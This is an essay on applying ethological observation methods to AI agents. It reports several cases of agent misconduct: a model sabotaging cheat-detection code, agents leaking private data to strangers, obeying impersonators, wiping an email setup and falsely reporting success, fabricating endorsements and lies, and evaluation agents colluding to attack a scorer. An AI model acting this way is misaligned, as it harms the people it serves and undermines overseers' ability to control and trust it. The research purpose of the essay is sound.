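Other groups soon repeated the finding with different data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), produced it by training models as small as half a billion parameters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. About 99% of their models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work, so the effect was not a by-product of damaged models producing nonsense. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity that they linked to a "toxic persona", and could increase or reduce the misaligned answers by strengthening or weakening it. *Nature* published a version of the original work in January 2026, which reported rates of misaligned answers as high as 50% in some models.

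All of this evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately fine-tuned on bad examples, and most of it consists of their answers to chat questions. It doesn't show how often an ordinary agent with an email account and a command line behaves this way. The closest work is an Anthropic study from November 2025, in which a model learned to cheat on programming tasks during training and then misbehaved in other ways. When the researchers had it work as a coding agent on their own project, it tried to sabotage the code for detecting such cheating in about 12% of runs. But they had given the model information about how to cheat and trained it on tasks they knew it could cheat on, so this figure doesn't measure how often agents in normal use would do the same.

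## Naturalistic observation of animals and what carries over to AI agents

An animal's behavior in an experiment can be a poor guide to its behavior elsewhere. Captive bonobos use tools to get food, but nobody had seen wild bonobos do so when *What animals do not do or fail to find* (Janmaat, 2019) compared field and laboratory research on primates. Captive animals have more time to handle objects and fewer distractions, such as predators. Ethologists, the biologists who study behavior, deal with this problem by watching animals mainly where they normally live.

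In 2019 Iyad Rahwan, Manuel Cebrian and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in a *Nature* paper, *Machine behaviour*. *Machine behaviour* argues that the engineers who build AI systems mostly study how well the systems do their jobs, and that biologists and social scientists should help study what else they do in the world. It borrows four questions that the Dutch zoologist Niko Tinbergen set out in 1963. The table applies them to the agent that invented a phone number while submitting an iPhone app.

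| Question | For an animal | For the invented phone number |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What sets the behavior off? | What in the form, the instructions and the model led to it? |
| Development | How does the behavior arise during the animal's life? | Which parts of training made it likely? |
| Function | How does it help the animal survive or breed? | Does it help agents finish tasks, so that developers keep models that do it? |
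| Evolution | How did it arise in the animal's ancestors? | Did earlier models do it, and did this one inherit it through shared data or methods? |

Taborsky (2014) notes that Tinbergen admitted the list was not quite logical. The list is still useful because people often answer one of its questions and think they have answered another. For example, knowing that the agent acted to avoid asking for help would not explain how training produced that tendency.

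### Describing before explaining

Tinbergen thought that a science of behavior had to start with description. He wrote in 1963 that "contempt for simple observation is a lethal trait in any science", and repeated the complaint that psychology had skipped the descriptive stage other natural sciences went through.

He didn't expect observers to stop using their imaginations, though. *Working across species down on the farm*, a history of animal research, quotes him telling a conference in 1955 that when his stickleback fish attacked one another, "I attack with them". He had once tried to stop doing this because it seemed unscientific, but he came to think it was indispensable as a source of ideas, as long as he knew he was doing it and checked the ideas afterwards.

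Ethologists record their descriptions in an ethogram, which *Back to Actual Behavior* defines as an exhaustive list of behaviors, each with criteria for deciding whether it has occurred. Behavior doesn't come already divided into the items on such a list. An article in The New York Review of Books points out that an observer has to guess which acts belong together, and that further watching may prove her wrong.

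One of the fullest ethograms covers the chimpanzees of the Mahale Mountains in Tanzania. *Ethogram and Ethnography of Mahale Chimpanzees* (Nishida, Kano and colleagues, 1999) builds on a glossary by the primatologist Jane Goodall and lists 515 terms, not counting synonyms. It classes 397 as anatomical and only 118 as functional. Roughly, an anatomical term describes a movement and a functional term describes what the movement is for.

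A catalogue of agent behavior could do the same. Two people who disagree about why an agent invented a phone number can still agree that the number appears nowhere earlier in the transcript. A few entries might look like this:

| Entry | Counts when the agent | Explanations it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unsourced entry | Fills in a field with a fact that nothing earlier in the transcript supports | Deceit, a guess, a belief that the field is a formality |
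| Unchanged retry | Repeats a failed command without altering it | Persistence, failure to read the error message |
| Note to others | Writes instructions in a file that other agents can read | Cooperation, an attempt to steer them |

A catalogue also makes it easier to notice behaviors that aren't in it. Nishie and Nakamura, in *Culture*, report that the Mahale ethograms let researchers identify new behaviors and follow them as they spread through the group. Without a written list, an observer who sees a chimpanzee do something odd must rely on memory to judge whether anyone has seen it before.

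The entries need examples as well as definitions. *Chimpanzee Behavior in the Wild* (Nishida, 2010), a later version of the Mahale catalogue, includes video clips so that new observers can check whether they are using a term as their predecessors did. Transcript excerpts would serve the same purpose for agents. Definitions and examples don't show how complete a catalogue is, which is a statistical question.

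### Choosing what to watch

Observers can't record everything a troop of baboons does, so they always take a sample, often without realizing that they have chosen how to take it. Altmann (1974), in *Observational Study of Behavior*, compares sampling methods and works out which questions each can answer. She assumes that the observer already has a question and at least a preliminary list of behaviors, so most of her rules are for counting known behaviors, not for discovering new ones. Bateson, in *Recording methods*, adds that choosing which animals to watch, and when, is separate from choosing how to record what they do.

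Ad libitum sampling means writing down whatever seems worth noting, as in ordinary field notes. It is the sampling rule closest to open-ended observation. Altmann values it for suggesting ideas and for recording rare but important events, and *Sampling methods in behavior research* likewise recommends it for forming questions but not for analysis. It misses behavior that doesn't attract the observer's attention. If the notes contain more fights between males than between females, males may fight more, or their fights may just be more conspicuous.

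Some researchers tried to correct for this bias by measuring how often each animal was visible. Altmann shows that the correction can make the bias worse. A low-ranking male might be in plain view all day except when he mates. The correction would then treat him as easy to observe and undercount his matings.

She also doubted some of her own data. Her baboon records with Stuart Altmann showed a midday peak in social behavior, possibly because the observers were more likely to take a break when nothing interesting was happening. Someone who stops reading a transcript whenever it gets dull will likewise end up with a record that makes the agent's work look more eventful than it is.

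In focal-animal sampling, the observer follows one animal for a set period and records everything it does from her list of behaviors, and how long it was in view. Altmann thinks this will usually be the best method. Because the observer has to stay with her animal, she sees it in places she would not otherwise have looked. The equivalent for agents is to pick a transcript at random and read all of it.

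This takes so much work that two observers recording about sixty categories of social behavior could manage little more than one 15-minute sample an hour. The method also misses what the rest of the group is doing. Someone who reads a single agent's transcript may see it receive a strange instruction from another agent without learning why the other agent sent it. She can open the other transcript later, but a primatologist can't go back to observe behavior she missed.

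A related method, sequence sampling, follows an interaction instead of an individual. For example, if one monkey attacks another, who turns on a third, who gets help from a fourth, the observer keeps recording until the chain ends. This method would suit tracking an instruction that passes through several agents, although the observer would have to decide which branch to follow if one agent sent it to five others.

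Scan sampling records what each animal is doing at preset moments. It gives a good estimate of how animals divide their time and shows whether they do the same things at once, but it misses short events. If an event happens once, at a time unrelated to the scans, and is shorter than the gap between them, then

P(a scan catches it) = length of the event / time between scans

Scanning every 30 minutes has a 10% chance of catching a single 3-minute event. Even if ten such events happen independently, the scans have a 35% chance of missing all of them.

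In the App Store run, scanning every half hour for ten days would produce 480 records. One or two would fall in the 45 minutes when the agent wrote and submitted the app, and nearly all the others would show it waiting for Apple. The records would accurately reflect how the agent spent its time, but they would probably not include the invented phone number.

The remaining rule is to record all occurrences of a few chosen behaviors in the whole group. This gives accurate rates only if the observer can see well, the behaviors attract attention, and they don't happen too often to write down. Among the baboons in Kenya, the method worked for noisy confrontations and for sexual mounting between adults. But notes on a confrontation often started with the noise and left out what had led to it.

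All-occurrence sampling is much easier to use on agents than on animals, because a program can search thousands of transcripts for a chosen pattern. But someone who reads only the matching lines will miss what led to them, just as an observer who records only the chosen behavior in animals does. The equivalent for AI agents is a targeted evaluation, which has the same limitation.

#### The trouble with yes or no

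Altmann's summary lists no recommended uses for one-zero sampling, in which the observer divides the time into periods and marks whether a behavior occurred at least once in each. Evaluators do this whenever they mark an agent's run "yes" or "no" for a behavior, so a run in which the agent invents one contact detail counts the same as a run in which it invents twelve.

It is possible to recover a rate from such marks, but only with a strong assumption. If the behavior occurs at random at a constant rate λ, the chance p₀ that a period of length t contains no instance is e^(−λt), so

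λ = −ln(p₀) / t

Suppose agent A invents something in 60 of 100 one-hour runs and agent B does so in 90. Agent B's score is 1.5 times agent A's, but the formula gives rates of about 0.9 inventions an hour for agent A and 2.3 for agent B, so agent B invents things about 2.5 times as often. The formula doesn't hold if one invention makes another more likely, as it might when an agent has to keep its story consistent.

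People like yes-or-no marks partly because different observers tend to agree on them. Altmann explains that this agreement isn't very reassuring, because observers can reach it without having seen the same things. If a mother glances at her infant three times, two observers will agree on "yes" as long as each saw at least one glance, but they will agree on the count only if they saw the same number. Still, a yes or a no is enough when a single occurrence matters, such as when an agent deletes a customer's database.

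These methods all record what happens. Janmaat suggests also asking what animals fail to find, what they don't do, and what they do only under certain conditions. Someone reading the App Store transcript with these questions in mind might have noticed that the agent asked its team about login details but never asked for a phone number.

### The killings at Gombe

Goodall began watching chimpanzees at Gombe, in Tanzania, in 1960, and for more than a decade she thought of them as fairly peaceful. In the early 1970s the community she was studying split into a northern group and a southern one. In January 1974 a field assistant, Hilali Matama, saw a party from the northern group catch a southern male called Godi, who was feeding alone. They held him down, beat him and bit him. He got away badly injured, and nobody saw him again. More attacks followed, and within about four years the southern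 group no longer existed.

This finding was exploratory because the researchers had not gone to Gombe to test whether chimpanzees kill their neighbors. The first attack they saw gave them a behavior to describe. Matama and his colleagues had followed the same animals for years, so they could describe more than the savage fight a visitor might have seen. They knew which group each animal belonged to and that some of the attackers had once lived alongside their victim.

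The obvious worry was that Goodall's team had caused the violence by giving the chimpanzees bananas to bring them close to camp. In *The Egalitarians* (1991), the anthropologist Margaret Power argued that this feeding had frustrated the animals and turned an open, peaceful society into a violent one. Watching Gombe for longer could not settle this, because the feeding was already part of the history of every chimpanzee there.

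#### Comparing 18 communities

Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, looked at other sites instead. They pooled records from 18 chimpanzee communities, which researchers had watched for a combined 426 years, and from 4 communities of bonobos. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees and graded the evidence for each:

- Observed (58): someone saw the attack.
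- Inferred (41): nobody saw it, but there was strong evidence, such as a body with several bite wounds.
- Suspected (53): for example, a healthy animal had disappeared.

The main analysis used only the 99 observed and inferred cases. In 62 of these, the victim came from another community, which is roughly one such killing for every seven years that researchers watched a community. A primatologist on a two-year project could easily have concluded that chimpanzees don't kill members of other communities.

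If human interference causes chimpanzees to kill each other, killing should be more common where researchers have fed them, where the protected area is small and where people have disturbed the habitat. If killing is adaptive, meaning killers tend to gain territory, food or mates, it should be more common where males are numerous and chimpanzees live close together. Wilson and colleagues also expected more killing in eastern than in western chimpanzees, which may have evolved differently.

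| | Human interference predicts | Adaptive explanation predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding by researchers | More killing | No effect | No clear effect |
| Smaller protected area | More killing | No effect | No clear effect |
| More disturbance | More killing | No effect | No clear effect |
| More adult males | No effect | More killing | More killing |
| Denser population | No effect | More killing | More killing |
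| Eastern chimpanzees | No effect | More killing | Probably more, but uncertain |

They specified 16 statistical models in advance, each with a different combination of these factors. The best-supported model included only the number of males and the population density, and the data supported it 6.8 times as strongly as the model with the three kinds of human interference. Records from individual sites fit this result. Chimpanzees at Ngogo, in Uganda, killed at the highest rate, though nobody had fed them and people had disturbed the site relatively little. Researchers recorded no killings at Bossou, the site that people had altered most.

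This was the confirmatory step, although it falls a little short of the standard of testing a hypothesis only on data that did not suggest it. The adaptive explanation grew partly out of the attacks at Gombe, which are in the dataset. People had already noticed there that the attackers ganged up, so it isn't very surprising that attackers from one community typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. The comparison between sites that had and had not fed their chimpanzees was a more independent test.

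The results also have some weaknesses. Adding the suspected cases changed the estimated effect of feeding from slightly negative to slightly positive, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. Site directors rated the level of disturbance at their own sites. The effect of having more males is partly arithmetic, because the analysis counted killings per community, and twenty males will kill more often than ten even if each is no more violent.

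Critics have mostly objected that averages hide local history. An article on ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* rejects the conclusion of Wilson and colleagues and points to the particular mix of poaching, crop raiding and habitat loss that one population has faced. The anthropologist Brian Ferguson makes a similar case at much greater length in his 2023 book, *Chimpanzees, War, and History*, which examines the sites one at a time.

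They have a point about single cases. The comparison is good evidence that chimpanzees kill each other even without feeding, and that feeding doesn't generally make them do so much more often. But it can't rule out that bananas contributed to Godi's death. Killing could also still depend on conditions that nobody measured, so the comparison doesn't quite justify calling the study solid evidence that chimpanzees are violent by nature, as the primatologist Frans de Waal does in *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees* (Weiler, 2014).

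In agent research, the equivalent of the bananas is anything the investigators put in the agent's surroundings. In the App Store run, one candidate is the warning about avoidable requests for help. If other teams find agents inventing contact details without any such warning, the warning can't be the whole explanation.

### How agents differ from chimpanzees

An observer's presence may change how animals behave. One photograph in Nishida's catalogue shows Ua, a female chimpanzee new to the group, who would not come down to the ground while people were there. Researchers spend years getting chimpanzees used to them, but an animal that tolerates people may also be easier for a poacher to approach.

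Reading a transcript after the run has ended can't change the agent's behavior, but the setting of the run can. Investigators often tell an agent that they are evaluating it, and some agents can infer this without being told.

Complete logs remove another difficulty of fieldwork, because the agent never goes out of sight and several people can study the same moment years later. But a transcript doesn't record the calculations inside the model. The bias in ad libitum sampling also remains, though with agents it affects which parts of an enormous record people read rather than what observers write down in the field.

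The biggest advantage of studying agents instead of animals is that researchers can copy and rerun an agent. Janmaat explains that field researchers who want to know whether an animal can take shortcuts through unfamiliar country have to wait for one to move to a new area. Even then, that animal may just be following others it meets there. Experiments on wild animals have other problems, such as subjects that get used to the test and groups that researchers can't split up. Restarting an agent avoids most of these problems, though runs that depend on live websites or people are harder to repeat because both will have changed.

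Developers often replace a model within months, whereas the median chimpanzee community in the 2014 study had been observed for 21 years. A catalogue of one model's behavior may therefore be out of date before anyone finishes it. It would make sense to treat successive models a little like related species and to record, for each behavior, which models have shown it and which have not.

Running many copies of an agent makes up for some of this. A thousand copies running for five days add up to more than thirteen years, about as long as Goodall's project had been going when Matama saw the attack on Godi. But each copy has run for only five days. The attack came after a community had split and its two halves had drifted apart over several years, and no number of five-day runs would show a change that slow. If some agent behaviors develop slowly, for example as notes build up in an agent's memory,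 investigators will have to leave a few agents running for a long time to see them.

It is also harder to separate what belongs to the agent from what belongs to its surroundings. Researchers can observe chimpanzees without giving them bananas, but an agent does nothing without instructions and tools, so there is no undisturbed version to compare it with. *AI Agent Behavioral Science*, a 2025 paper by Lin Chen and colleagues that develops a program much like Rahwan's for language-model agents, therefore treats behavior as a product of the whole system and its context. On this view, a catalogue entry should name the scaffold, tools and instructions as well as the model.

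A published study of agents can end up in the text that developers use to train the next model. That model may then have learned what the researchers were looking for, or which answers they regarded as a bad sign. Goodall's books, by contrast, had no effect on how chimpanzees behaved. A team could keep some of its test situations private, but that would make its work harder for others to check.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere compare research on AI scheming, in which a system secretly pursues aims its developers don't share, with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, too readily saw human traits in their animals and lacked a clear theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes.

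One of those researchers, Herbert Terrace, had taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim and at first believed that Nim was making sentences. He changed his mind when he saw on videotape how often the teachers had made the same signs moments earlier. People who read agents' transcripts can make the same check fairly easily. When an agent does something that looks like its own idea, they can search everything it read beforehand for a suggestion from a person, a file or a web page.

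## What open-ended observation of AI agents has turned up

Accounts of AI agents doing something surprising often leave out what the investigators were looking for. A group that sets out to catch an agent leaking a bank account number, and succeeds, has run a targeted evaluation, even if the setting is unusual. It helps to sort the published cases by what the investigators were looking for, what appeared, how someone noticed it, and whether it was a new kind of behavior or a new instance of a known kind. Most of the well-known cases are new instances of something people had already described. The few exceptions are mostly thinly documented, but they matter most to the argument for open-ended observation.

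### Six agents, twenty researchers, two weeks

Shapira and colleagues studied six AI agents in February 2026 for *Agents of Chaos*. Four used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had an owner with authority over it, but most of the probing came from other people, who reached the agents by email or on Discord, a chat service.

The published cases seem to come from deliberate tests rather than from waiting to see what would happen. Besides the eleven main case studies, the group lists five more as failed attempts, mostly because the agent behaved well. All sixteen begin with an objective, and ten of those objectives start with the word "test".

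An agent called Jarvis refused to give a researcher the planted social security number, but when he asked for the whole email, Jarvis sent it with the number, the bank details and some medical information still in it. Another test was whether a stranger could pass for the owner. A researcher changed their Discord display name to match the owner's, and an agent called Ash noticed that the account's ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where Ash had no record of the first attempt. Ash accepted the name, deleted its own memory files and gave the impostor administrative access.

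In both cases the researchers had described the failure before it happened, and the test showed them a way to cause it. Knowing how the failure was caused matters to whoever has to repair the agent. For example, a rule against answering questions about social security numbers would not have stopped Jarvis from passing on the email.

Most of the failures also fit a list that was already public. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, publishes ten leading risks for applications built on language models, and Shapira and colleagues match five of them to failures they saw. On the project's website, they count ten case studies as vulnerabilities, and by their matching the list covers seven of these. In the other three, an agent's replies about Chinese politics broke off with an "unknown error", an agent made larger and larger concessions to a researcher who kept blaming it, and an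 agent spread a false alarm about a person. The matching is a little generous, since one of the five risks, "excessive agency", could describe many things an agent does wrong.

### Objectives that came later

The objectives in a finished paper can be tidier than the work was. The case study on endless loops, for example, began by accident when two agents, Ash and Flux, seemed to be answering each other without end. Their owner panicked and took Flux down. A person turned out to have been prompting the agents every few messages, but the group still found the idea interesting and made four deliberate attempts to produce a real loop.

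On the fourth attempt, a researcher got two agents to keep replying to each other by telling each to answer whatever the other posted. The agents did so for about an hour, then ended the scheduled jobs that kept the exchange going. In the first version of their paper, Shapira and colleagues said the exchange lasted at least nine days, about two hundred times as long. The group has since published its logs and had a coding agent check the case studies against them. It does not say whether this check exposed the mistake, but correcting it required the logs.

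The third attempt, part of a targeted test, produced a behavior that nobody was testing for. Flux read its own earlier messages in the shared channel and mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself. It then began posting its source code publicly to compare itself with the supposed copy. Ash correctly described the confusion in the chat but did nothing about it, and Flux worked it out after about six minutes. Shapira and colleagues say that nothing like this can happen to an agent working alone and that no common evaluation covers it. That makes it one of the study's better candidates for a new category.

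The objective of the last case study must also have been written afterwards, because it asks whether agents warn one another about people, while the description of the method says that the behavior "emerged organically". Natalie Shapira had separately asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When their owner reminded both agents to check their email, they posted summaries of what they had been doing, and Doug told Mira that Shapira's request looked like an attempt to probe their systems. Mira then said it would stop complying. The researchers found no record of this decision in Mira's memory files, so it may not have lasted beyond the conversation.

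This observation led to a test. After the two weeks, Shapira posed as Ash's owner, made up an emergency about a dangerous man, and told Ash to spread the word. Ash emailed everyone on its mailing list, and within minutes other participants were asking her about the message. The test didn't really follow up the observation, because Doug had warned Mira without being asked, while Ash was carrying out what looked like its owner's orders. Measuring how often agents warn each other would require giving many pairs of agents a suspicious request and then leaving them alone.

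### The disabled email client

The study's best-known case also started with an objective. Shapira asked Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password, to see whether it would tell its owner. Ash didn't share the password but revealed in a public channel that there was a secret. She then asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool to delete email, and she kept pressing it to find another way.

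Ash eventually mentioned that it could reset the whole email account, which it called the "nuclear" option. Shapira asked for the reset, but Ash kept looking for alternatives and then asked her again to choose. She approved the reset, and approved it again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then wiped its email setup and reported that the secret was gone. Ash's owner checked the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there.

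Shapira saw the reset happen during the conversation, and the owner found that it had achieved nothing. If the owner hadn't checked the mailbox, the false report might have gone unnoticed, because the transcript contains a confident statement that the job was done.

Shapira had not planned for the agent to destroy anything. Futurism's *That Escalated Quickly* repeats her comment to *Wired* that she hadn't expected things to "break so fast". The paper is less straightforward about this. It says that Ash at first showed robustness by keeping the secret, but it also counts the later failure, which came "through a different vector", as a successful demonstration of the group's hypothesis. A hypothesis that any failure can confirm is a weak one. The case is stronger as an unplanned observation, which is worth reporting without a hypothesis.

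The incident is also a little less strange than the short version suggests. A non-owner asked for the reset and confirmed it twice, though she had no right to. Someone checking for excessive agency or for obedience to strangers would probably have flagged the transcript, so this was a new instance of a broad category that was already known.

### The arrests list

No one had set an objective for what happened next. The day after the reset, Ash's owner told it to summarize the previous day and post about it. Ash posted its account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, claiming that nuclear options work. A day later, acquaintances outside the lab told the group that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests". That agent accused Ash of credential theft, saying it had accessed and deleted a confidential password without authorization.

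Nobody in the study was looking for this or was in a position to see it happen. A sandbox with six agents could not have produced it, because it depended on a platform that the researchers didn't control, with millions of registered agents. They heard about it only because somebody they knew had come across the post.

An agent that keeps a public record of other agents' supposed crimes is a good candidate for a new category of failure. A list of agent failures written in early 2026 would probably have included false statements, but not an agent judging another guilty because of the other's own boastful post. With this category in mind, a developer could give an agent a misleading account of another agent's conduct and test whether it makes an accusation, and whether other agents then treat the accused one differently.

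The evidence is thin, though. Shapira and colleagues have a picture of the list, but the post no longer exists. They had none of the other agent's transcripts, and they don't report what instructions it had. A person may have told it to play the sheriff, so although such a list did appear, it's unclear whether an agent came up with the idea.

### What one counterexample shows

Shapira and colleagues argue that one counterexample is enough. Their argument relies on the fact that it takes much more evidence to show that an agent is robust than to show that it isn't. For example, one disclosure to a stranger refutes the claim that an agent keeps its owner's data private, while even a thousand refusals don't prove it.

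This reasoning is sound, and it means the group did not need to estimate rates, which two weeks of improvised probing could not have supplied. But a counterexample refutes a claim only under the conditions that produced it. According to OpenClaw's security guidance, its agents are not meant to serve several people, and strangers should not have direct access to them. The researchers acknowledge that they set this guidance aside and gave their agents unrestricted use of the command line, and they call the system "homebrewed". Their results show that such a system is unsafe, but they are weaker evidence about a system that follows the guidance.

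The number of attempts matters too. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before someone found the trick with the new channel. In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a "constitution" kept in an online document that the researcher could edit. He then added holidays on which Ash was meant to do harmful things, such as getting other agents to shut down. Ash refused about half the time, and after each refusal he reworded the instructions until it complied.

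In 200 independent attempts, an agent that fails 2% of the time has a 98% chance of producing at least one counterexample, and an agent that fails 20% of the time is almost certain to produce one. Finding a counterexample therefore hardly distinguishes the two agents, although the second fails ten times as often. This is less of a problem in security, where an attacker can also keep trying, than in comparing models.

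The asymmetry also means that almost no result can count in an agent's favor. Ash refused more than fourteen versions of one attack, including instructions hidden in an image and fake system commands. It also refused to forge the sender of an email when Shapira presented the request as a harmless challenge. Shapira and colleagues rightly say that a failed attempt doesn't prove a behavior can't happen. But they also say that they didn't record every failed attempt, so nobody can estimate a success rate from their logs.

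The rationale also doesn't cover the study's most surprising observation, since nobody had claimed that agents don't keep lists of arrests. The list is worth taking seriously because it suggests a question nobody had asked.

### The AI Village

The AI Village, a project that has run agents in public since April 2025, comes closer to observing agents without a list of behaviors to look for. The staff give each agent a computer, internet access, a Google account and access to a group chat, and they set a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity. By the end of 2025 they had set 16 goals for 19 models. Kapoor and colleagues put the project's cost at about $50,000 a year.

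Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, mentions that the staff were interested in how agents handle ambiguity, what they do when stuck and whether they fabricate information. The staff had therefore already considered that agents might fabricate information, so it was not an unknown unknown when they did.

Over two weeks, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists, but they had invented most of the addresses, and only a few dozen emails arrived. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky traces one false claim through these emails. The agents were promoting a tool that helps people find out which benefits they qualify for. One charity, Heifer International, replied and turned them down. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. Dozens of emails later, Claude Opus 4.1, which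 had received a rejection of its own, wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool around the world. Its memory file contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim.

Making things up is an old failure, but the record also shows how the claim grew as it passed from one agent to another and from an agent's memory into its next email. A test that asks a model one factual question at a time would miss this growth. A designer who has read the emails could test for it by planting a slightly false claim in an agent's memory and tracking how it changes.

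Gemini 2.5 Pro kept clicking the wrong places on the screen, blamed bugs in the software, and recorded those bugs in its memory, which seems to have led it to expect more of them. It spent about two weeks convinced that it was trapped, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help", which made the problem easy to notice. Models often make mistakes about software, but an agent whose own notes turn its misclicks into a lasting belief that the software is broken is close to a new category. The staff stepped in, and for a later goal the agents gave one another "therapy nudges", which included reminders to check where a bug was really coming from.

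Tekofsky calls these events existence proofs and points out that the Village has only one copy of each model, with one memory, so nobody can say whether a fresh Gemini would have come to the same conclusion. She also writes that the oversight failures of 2025, including the invented partnerships and the unwanted emails, "could have been foreseen", although their severity and form were hard to predict. Her account fits Evan Hubinger's guess that the unknown unknowns will mostly be variations on known problems.

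#### What watching missed

The Village also shows how much people can miss while watching. In the earlier of her two articles, written after 16 models had run for dozens to hundreds of hours each, Tekofsky said the staff hadn't noticed any case of an agent stating an intention to lie and then lying. The staff later searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for such cases and found 64 in which an agent said it would make something up and then did, for example by reporting a fake web address.

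That is about one case for every 1,700 summaries. Some of the cases may have occurred after the earlier article, since more models had run by then. But behavior that rare is easy to overlook without a targeted search, and the staff could run one because they knew what to look for. In the open-ended part of the project, they had watched agents say false things that happened to suit them, and that led them to do the search.

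Viewers found o3, an OpenAI model, deceitful. The staff had seen it invent a placeholder, such as a made-up username, when it couldn't find the real one. They guessed that it later forgot the placeholder was fake. They then compared o3 with the other models and report that it did this often, while none of the others had the habit. They give no figures, so an outsider can't tell how large the difference was.

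#### Outside readers

Because the Village publishes its records, outsiders can read them. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, followed the daily runs as an outside field observer. In December 2025 the agents, instructed to perform acts of kindness, sent thank-you emails to strangers, some of whom considered them spam. One recipient was Rob Pike, a well-known software engineer. The programmer Simon Willison couldn't easily find the email to Pike in the Village's own replay, so he used his browser's developer tools to get the data behind the page, which included what looked like full transcripts.

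*The Best Lack All Conviction*, an outsider's account of a single day in the Village, describes a small incident that may matter more than the spam. Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that it would answer a reader's comment on its blog and said it had mentioned the comment earlier. But it was Claude Opus 4.5 that had mentioned it, and the comment was on Opus's blog. Sonnet searched its own blog for the comment and couldn't find it.

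Flux mistook its own messages for another agent's, and Sonnet mistook another agent's message for its own. The incidents involved different models, scaffolds and groups of people, and each seems minor on its own. Together they suggest a category such as "loses track of which agent said what in a shared channel", and two cases are enough to define it and start counting.

### Two copies of Claude with nothing to do

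The clearest example of an unforeseen behavior comes from conversations between two copies of Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic describes in the model's May 2025 system card. The researchers gave the copies hardly any instructions because they were studying the model's possible welfare and wanted to see what it would do when it was free to choose.

In nearly every conversation, the two copies of the model soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By about thirty turns, most conversations had moved on to cosmic unity and gratitude, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor, a state that conversations tend to drift into from many starting points, and said it had not trained the model to do this. The researchers then counted words in 200 conversations and found "consciousness" in every one.

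The same pattern appeared in automated alignment evaluations that gave the model a task or a role to play. About 13% of those interactions reached the same state within fifty turns. The evaluations had a different, fixed purpose, and a score for harmful behavior would not have shown the drift.

A tester in 2024 probably would not have listed "drifts into mystical gratitude" as a behavior to check for, so this category was new by the rule of thumb about lists. It was perhaps less new to hobbyists. In 2024 Andy Ayrey had two copies of an earlier Claude model talk without supervision in a project called Infinite Backrooms, and they produced mock scripture, among other things. Whether a category counts as unknown depends on whose knowledge is considered, and Anthropic's researchers may not have read the same parts of the internet as the hobbyists.

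The case is also limited as evidence about agents because the two copies were only talking, with no tools, accounts or tasks. Two copies of one model are also likely to reinforce each other's habits more than a model and a person would. And because the behavior is harmless, the case doesn't show that open-ended observation finds dangerous kinds of behavior as readily as odd ones.

### Where the list came first

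Observation in an open setting can still be targeted. *Emergence World* (2026) describes a simulated world in which agents from several vendors live together for long periods, and argues that some dynamics appear only over weeks. The agents can combine actions in ways that surprise their makers, but the company that built the world decided in advance which actions were available and which acts would count as "crimes". A tally of crimes is therefore a targeted measurement, like an error count from a live product.

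The company also reported its own results. It has released the prompts, the configuration and the traces of votes, proposals and tool calls behind its tables, so others can check the counts. But it offers full logs only for "representative" runs, which it chose itself. Kapoor and colleagues point to a similar weakness in a 25-hour run in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, built a design tool. Only the people who carried out that run have reported on it.

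The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 grew out of a much narrower test, an OpenAI hacking evaluation. OpenAI meant to keep the agents in the evaluation isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them ended up sharing a message board that nobody had authorized, and roughly 700 joined the attack. METR (2026) investigated independently, using more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts. It concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at finding out how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less at stealing the answers.

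Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, three days after it ended and before the people running the test had reported anything wrong. OpenAI's technical report says the company found on July 20 that its own agents had probably been responsible. The open-ended reading of the transcripts came later still. METR says its data lacks a small part of the relevant communication, and that the transcripts were so many and long that it had to delegate much of the analysis, often to unreliable help.

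Researchers had written about agents colluding and escaping from sandboxes well before 2026, so a monitor's list could already have included the right description, "contacts agents it should be isolated from." The scale was new, and a designer who had imagined two agents exchanging messages might not have planned for hundreds sharing a board. How the agents organized themselves was perhaps also new, and that kind of detail can be learned only by reading their messages.

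Outside researchers, such as those who traced agents running on Tencent's cloud in October 2026, may have even less information. They can often describe what an agent did to other systems, but they can't tell whether it followed its instructions unless they also obtain those instructions, so an agent that looks out of control to them may be doing exactly what its operator asked.

### The cases side by side

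| Case | What investigators were looking for | What appeared | How someone noticed | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jarvis and the private email | Disclosure to a stranger | Disclosure when the request was for the whole email | A planned check | The instance |
| Flux and its "twin" | Endless loops | An agent took its own messages for a copy's | Watching the chat | Possibly the category |
| The disabled email client | Whether Ash would tell its owner a secret | Ash wiped its email setup and wrongly reported success | The conversation, then the owner's mailbox | The instance |
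| The arrests list | Nothing | Another agent accused Ash of theft | Acquaintances saw the post | Possibly the category, on thin evidence |
| Emails to charities | Broad questions, including fabrication | An invented endorsement that kept growing | Staff found the emails | The instance |
| The "trapped" Gemini | Broad questions about agents that get stuck | Misclicks became a lasting belief in bugs | The agent published a plea | Possibly the category |
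| Spiritual bliss | What Claude does when left free | Drift into mystical themes | Reading, then word counts | The category, at least for Anthropic |
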